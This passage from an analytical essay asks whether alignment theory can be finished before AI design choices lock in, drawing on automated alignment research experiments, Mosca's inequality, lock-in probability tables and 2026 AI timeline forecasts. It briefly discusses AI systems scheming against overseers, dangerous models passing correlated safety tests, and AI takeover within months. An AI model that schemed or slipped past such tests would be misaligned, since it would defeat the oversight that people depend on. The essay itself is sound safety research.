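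The comparison favoured the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In another experiment, closer to the companies' plans for crunch time, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It raised that version's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

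These experiments also bear on Nesov's argument. Agents that began with a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. But when Chen and colleagues removed the agents' survey of earlier research, the improvement on flattery fell from 29% to 21% of what was possible. This is weak evidence, since they ran each version only once, but it suggests that a body of published work may be more useful to AI agents doing research than one unfinished proposal. However, Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different starting direction helped, mainly because agents left to themselves all tried similar things.

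Neither study tested the kind of theory Nesov has in mind. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because a computer scored each one automatically, and no such score exists for a theory of agency. Anthropic's reason for the work is more modest. It wants safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

### Which results people can check

Mathematics is the part of alignment theory that people can check most reliably. A proof written in a language such as Lean is precise enough for a small program to verify every step. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof about the densest way to stack spheres, but the referees were only 99% certain it was correct. He and his colleagues finished a machine-checked version in 2014. AI has since begun to write such proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean.

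If a program can check proofs, people could accept one from an AI they don't trust, so R could come much sooner for a problem already stated in mathematical terms. But the program confirms only that the conclusion follows from the definitions. It could verify that a method satisfies the formula for differential privacy, but not that an ε of 16 protects anyone. Similarly, a correct proof that an AI is "aligned" gives no assurance about things people care about that the definition leaves out.

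Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research depends on judgements of this kind. They worry that AI systems doing this research, even honest ones, could convince people that a dangerous model is safe. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes no person would, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

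Many AI researchers may also share the same blind spot. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of three safety tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all three 0.1% of the time. But if half of each test's wrong passes come from a mistaken assumption that all three tests share, it passes all three about 5% of the time, which is fifty times as often as someone who assumed independence would estimate.

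The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic. He thinks people have a real chance of safely automating alignment research if they meet three conditions:

- They need to be able to judge the quality of the research, including the parts that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle.
- They must prevent AI systems from scheming, which means secretly working against them, or find a way to get good research from systems that do.
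- They have to provide enough time, data, computing power and staff.

Carlsmith expects conceptual work to be the hardest to judge, because people can evaluate it only by thinking about it and have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. He would automate experimental research first and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. This order is sensible, but it leaves the theory most likely to recommend a different design until last. That theory could arrive after the lock-in date even if every step succeeded.

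### Faster work within the existing paradigm

AI could also make the current paradigm harder to leave by making research within it more productive. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that, across science in general, most AI tools speed up existing methods, so researchers lose more by giving those methods up. In the condition for switching, this would raise D, the loss from falling behind.

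Chen and colleagues provide measurements, which Mabrok does not. They found that 98% of the agents' methods for flattery were variations on one published approach, and 95% of those for power-seeking used the same family of training methods. The agents changed approach on two other problems when something else worked better, so they weren't simply copying the literature. But they were always choosing between ways to train the same kind of model.

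Mabrok also gives reasons for hope. AI systems are trained on texts about abandoned ideas as well as successful ones, and they have no careers to protect. They could search old theories for solutions to present problems, or work out how a science might have developed from different starting points.

People can also ask AI agents for more original methods. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another AI rated as new enough, the agents found a much better way to reduce power-seeking but a worse way to reduce flattery. The researchers could compare the results because they had a test for each problem. A proposal for a different kind of AI would be much harder to judge, since someone might have to build the system first.

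## Calculating how much time is left for theory

Cryptographers preparing for quantum computers use a simple rule to decide whether a slow change will finish in time. Similar arithmetic shows how much time alignment theory would lose if AI design choices were locked in early.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that organisations must replace their encryption before anyone builds a large quantum computer, and sooner still if their data has to stay secret for a long time. His rule, known as Mosca's inequality, compares three lengths of time. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the replacement takes, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. It is already too late to protect all the data if

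x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for ten years and needs seven years to replace its encryption, and a quantum computer able to break the current encryption will be ready in 15 years. A record the hospital sends in year seven, just before it finishes, has to stay secret until year 17, but an eavesdropper who stored it can read it in year 15. To protect every record, the hospital would have to finish by year five.

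Nobody knows z, so the rule gives a probability of being too late. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2025) surveyed 26 experts, who put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15. The hospital needs 17 years in total, so by these estimates it is already more likely than not to be too late.

For alignment theory, the corresponding rule is that a result comes too late to affect a choice if

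research time + adoption lag > time until lock-in.

This is the deadline R + a < L, rearranged and measured in years from now. Mosca did not propose this use of his inequality. The rates in the worked examples are invented.

Cryptographers already have replacements and only have to wait for organisations to install them, while alignment theorists must also allow for an unknown number of years of research. But a developer who receives a theory too late for one model may be able to use it in the next, whereas nobody can take back a message that an eavesdropper has stored.

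### Adding lock-in to the arrival of AI

Suppose transformative AI arrives at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, which means that it has roughly a 10% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't come already. The average wait is 1/0.1, or ten years. A project that needs n years, including adoption, finishes first with probability

e^(−0.1n).

For a five-year project, this is 61%.

Now suppose the choice the theory is meant to guide also locks in at a rate of 0.1 a year, independently of when transformative AI arrives. The rates add, so the expected time until the first of the two events falls from ten years to 1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 5 years. The five-year project then finishes in time with probability e^(−0.2 × 5), or 37%.

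| Years the project needs | Chance of finishing before transformative AI | Chance of finishing before both transformative AI and lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 67% |
| 5 | 61% | 37% |
| 10 | 37% | 14% |
| 20 | 14% | 2% |

Early lock-in hurts long projects most. Differential privacy took at least eight years to get from a definition to routine use. If somebody published a complete alignment theory today and developers took eight years to adopt it, the theory would have a 45% chance of reaching practice before transformative AI, but only a 20% chance of reaching it before both transformative AI and lock-in.

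A constant rate probably overstates the chance of early lock-in, because switching costs usually build up over years. If the yearly risk of lock-in instead starts at zero and rises steadily, with the average lock-in date still ten years away, the five-year project has a 50% chance of finishing in time rather than 37%.

Lock-in also has less effect on a theory that bears on several choices. If three choices each lock in independently at a rate of 0.1 per year, there is a 94% chance that at least one is still open after five years, and the theory has a 57% chance of being ready to guide an open choice before transformative AI arrives. The 57% figure would be too high if a race between companies closed all three choices together, or if the only one left open hardly mattered.

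### Choices that reopen

The 37% also depends on the assumption that a choice stays locked in for good. Companies decide much of a model's design again each time they train a new one, so this assumption is often too pessimistic.

Suppose a new generation of models begins every two years, and each has a 50% chance of reopening a locked-in choice. A reopened choice can lock in again at the same rate as before. If the choice is locked in when theorists finish their work, they can wait for it to reopen, provided transformative AI doesn't arrive first.

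Under these assumptions, the choice has a 79% chance of being open after five years. Counting the cases in which theorists have to wait, the project succeeds 58% of the time, so reopening removes 87% of the loss from lock-in. If the choice reopened in only one generation out of ten, the project would succeed 47% of the time, and reopening would still remove about 41% of the loss.

Real models appear much more often than every two years. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A company that trains models this often has many opportunities to change its training text or reward system.

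A company is much less likely to change its programming tools or general paradigm with each new model, so the chance that any one model reopens those choices may be very low. But that chance accumulates over several models. If only 3% of new models reopened a choice and a company trained eight models in two years, the choice would have a 22% chance of being reopened in that time.

### Lock-in that comes late or arrives with AI

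Lock-in after transformative AI arrives costs theorists nothing by this measure, because arrival was already the deadline. The five-year project keeps its 61% chance.

The loss also disappears if transformative AI and lock-in always happen at the same time. A single breakthrough might cause both, much as Byrnes expects for a brain-like algorithm. The average lock-in date would be ten years away, as in the first example, but theorists would have ten years on average instead of five.

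In an intermediate case, half of the yearly risk of lock-in comes from events of this kind and the other half is independent. The combined rate is then 0.15 per year instead of 0.2, so theorists have 6.7 years on average, and the five-year project succeeds 47% of the time.

Lock-in might also come a fixed time before transformative AI. A gap of one year lowers the project's chance of finishing in time to 55%. A gap of five years lowers it to 37%, because the project then finishes in time only if transformative AI is at least ten years away.

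| Assumption about lock-in | Chance for a five-year project |
|---|---|
| None, or only on or after the arrival of transformative AI | 61% |
| Rate of 0.1, but half of the generations reopen the choice | 58% |
| Always one year before arrival | 55% |
| Rate of 0.1, with half of the risk shared with arrival | 47% |
| Rate of 0.1, independent of arrival | 37% |
| Always five years before arrival | 37% |

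The definition of transformative AI affects the size of the gap. If it means AI that has already changed the economy, it will arrive only after companies have built factories and robots and reorganised their work. Kokotajlo has used this delay to argue that the point of no return could come before economic growth speeds up. He draws a comparison with European expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. The comparison shows that a forecast of economic change can be a poor guide to when people lose control, but it concerns political power, so it doesn't show that technical choices lock in equally early.

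### When early research is worth more

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) explains why the usefulness of a year of research depends on when it is done. The calculation ignores this and treats every year of research as equally useful.

Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less people know about what form it will take and what would help. Someone who works on it early may choose the wrong problem, do something others would have done anyway, or work slowly because better tools don't exist yet. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

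But Ord also gave several reasons to do some work early. One is course setting, which means checking whether a large effort is going in the right direction and changing its direction if not. An early correction improves all the work that follows, as does learning a skill or making an organisation run better. Recruiting can help even more because recruits bring in others, and Ord guessed that one hour of it could produce a hundred hours of later work.

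His last reason is serial depth. Some projects have stages that people must complete in order, as builders finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next. If a theory needs a long series of such stages, extra researchers at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was less sure of this reason than of the others. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't tell whether research would need longer.

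Lock-in can make it worth starting theoretical work now rather than waiting, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the value of specific research rises tenfold over 25 years as people learn more about the danger, a gain of about 10% a year. If transformative AI arrives at a rate of 0.1 per year, the risk of being too late cancels that gain almost exactly, so it hardly matters when theorists do the work. If lock-in adds another 0.1 per year to the risk of being too late, each year of delay loses about a tenth of the work's value.

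This applies only to theory that guides design choices. Lock-in partly helps theory about a fixed design, because the more firmly developers commit to a design, the less likely theorists are to study the wrong one. A theorist in 2014 couldn't have studied how transformers reason, because transformers weren't introduced until 2017, and a theory of some other architecture might have been useless by then.

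In 2014, Ord recommended spending most of the next decade on course setting, skills and recruitment, with more specific research in the decades after that. Experts in a recent survey had given a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI. Ord's decade ended in 2024, so by his reasoning specific research should now make up a larger share of the work, and a still larger share if AI is closer than those experts thought.

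A reader of the version published with the Global Priorities Project gave another reason to start early. Suppose AI could become dangerous in ten years or in fifty, and most safety research will happen more than twenty years from now. If the danger comes in ten years, less research will have been done by then, so work done now will make up a larger share of the total. The same argument favours early work on design choices that might lock in soon, because if they stay open for longer, plenty of other people will have time to study them.

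### Serial and parallel research

Nate Soares, of MIRI, thinks serial depth is the main obstacle. In his simplified model, aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in separate pieces that each take five years, so 180 people could finish that work in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years makes success impossible because 24 years is too short to finish the 25-year pieces, even if the faster progress lets researchers complete all 900 person-years of parallel work.

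Soares thinks that observing the behaviour of existing AI systems is mostly parallel work, because many people can do it at once, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is mostly serial. He points to the history of mathematics and physics, where one generation often builds a field on slightly wrong ideas, and the next learns those ideas well enough to replace them. He doubts that any number of researchers could complete alignment theory within five years if it has to go through this process three times.

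Soares's argument counts especially against leaving theory until crunch time, when there would be a lot of labour but very few years. In the calculation with constant rates, a 25-year project has an 8% chance of finishing before transformative AI and a 0.7% chance of finishing before both transformative AI and lock-in, and hiring ten times as many people changes neither probability. Theory that might recommend a different paradigm has to be finished before lock-in, the earlier deadline, and it is also the kind of work that Soares expects to be serial and therefore slower.

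Soares chose the 25-year figure to illustrate his point and did not measure it. The figure fits poorly with learning from human preferences, which worked from the start, but he would probably not count that as conceptual work.

One critic noted that planners may not know which work is serial until somebody has done some of the parallel work. Another thought that developers might never need a complete theory. If rough methods are good enough to control each generation of AI, its systems could help researchers find better methods for the next, as long as those methods are ready before the next generation is.

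AI could also shorten the serial part. A chain of steps that takes people 25 years would take 2.5 years if AI systems could do each step ten times as fast. As with other AI-assisted theory, people would still have to check the work, and the work might come after the design choices have locked in.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasters disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, partly because they mean different things by it. The AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo, changed its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,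 2026) reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence.

The largest change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. A company at this stage would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only an even chance of reaching this stage before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

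Their main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%. Among the model's scenarios that matched the new estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

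A forecast that can move by more than a year in three months is a weak basis for planning. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, described their analysis of why the model had failed as highly preliminary, and warned of possible errors. METR's estimate also covers only one company.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warned equally against plans that need more time than this and plans that fail if the important events take longer. He also reported that Christiano, one of the researchers behind learning from human preferences, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

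The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes such early dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he argues that forecasters rely too much on tidy test problems that a computer can mark. Data from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work shows AI completing much shorter tasks. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it had not released comparable figures, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

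Two other sources give later dates. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has separate questions about "weakly general AI", which must pass a set of mental tests, and a first general AI system, which must also be able to control a robot. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. Its milestone is AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

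| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 |
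| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than 90% of professionals | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

The last four forecasts predate METR's report, and the forecasters may have changed their minds since. Recent experience also counts against the latest dates. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. This is a reason to give the institute's dates less weight, although 18 months is a short test for a forecast that extends to the middle of the century.

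### What lock-in costs under each forecast

To compare these forecasts, the table uses median arrival dates for transformative AI of one, six and 24 years after December 2026. These roughly match the forecasts from the AI Futures Project for AI that outperforms top experts, from Metaculus for a general AI system, and from the institute's experts. None of the three milestones is quite the same as transformative AI. The table uses constant rates, with a lock-in rate of 0.1 a year. The final column assumes that a new generation arrives every two years and that half of these generations reopen the choice.

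| Median arrival | Average time without lock-in | Average time with lock-in | Five-year project, no lock-in | With lock-in | With lock-in and reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 1.3 years | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| 6 years | 8.7 years | 4.6 years | 56% | 34% | 53% |
| 24 years | 34.6 years | 7.8 years | 87% | 52% | 85% |

If transformative AI is about a year away, lock-in takes away only about two months on average, because there is little time to lose. Almost any five-year project is then too late, with or without lock-in. If transformative AI is 24 years away, lock-in takes away nearly 27 years on average, and the project's chance of finishing in time falls by 34 percentage points.

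So people who expect AI to take a long time have the most reason to worry about early lock-in. They also have the best reason to expect design choices to reopen, because over several more decades the field will probably train many more generations of models and may change paradigm. If choices do reopen, early lock-in lowers the project's chance under the longest forecast by less than two percentage points.

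A theorist who thinks AI will probably arrive next year should still take lock-in into account. If the theorist gives the three forecasts equal weight, a five-year project has a 49% chance of finishing before transformative AI, and 98% of that chance comes from the two later forecasts. Lock-in lowers the 49% chance to 29%. A theorist who chooses a five-year project is in effect betting that AI will take longer, and should judge the danger of lock-in on that assumption.

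In this calculation, lock-in also reduces a project's chance by the same proportion under every forecast. If a project needs n years and the lock-in rate is λ, its chance is multiplied by e^(−λn), which is 0.61 when λ is 0.1 and n is five. Theorists could therefore compare a project that guides design choices with one for a fixed design without first agreeing on a timeline, as long as both would take the same time.

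### Forecasts of lock-in dates

The AI Futures Project, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute forecast what AI will be able to do, but none of them gives a date after which developers would refuse to change a design. Kokotajlo came closer in November 2020, when he estimated about a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* includes that estimate in a history of his AI timelines, although he argued in 2020 that the date of the point of no return and the date forecast by an AI timeline could be years apart. Mowshowitz thinks it realistic but unlikely that people will pass the full point of no return in 2027.

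Both statements concern people's overall influence over AI, so neither gives a rate for the lock-in of a training method or an architecture. The rate of 0.1 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. A five-year project would keep 90% of its chance of finishing in time at a rate of 0.02, but only 22% at a rate of 0.3.

Forecasters could narrow this range by asking about particular choices. They might estimate the chance that a leading company would switch by the end of 2028 to a more readable model that was 5% less capable but that its own researchers judged safer. The estimates would probably vary widely between choices, and a theorist could use them to decide which choice to study first.
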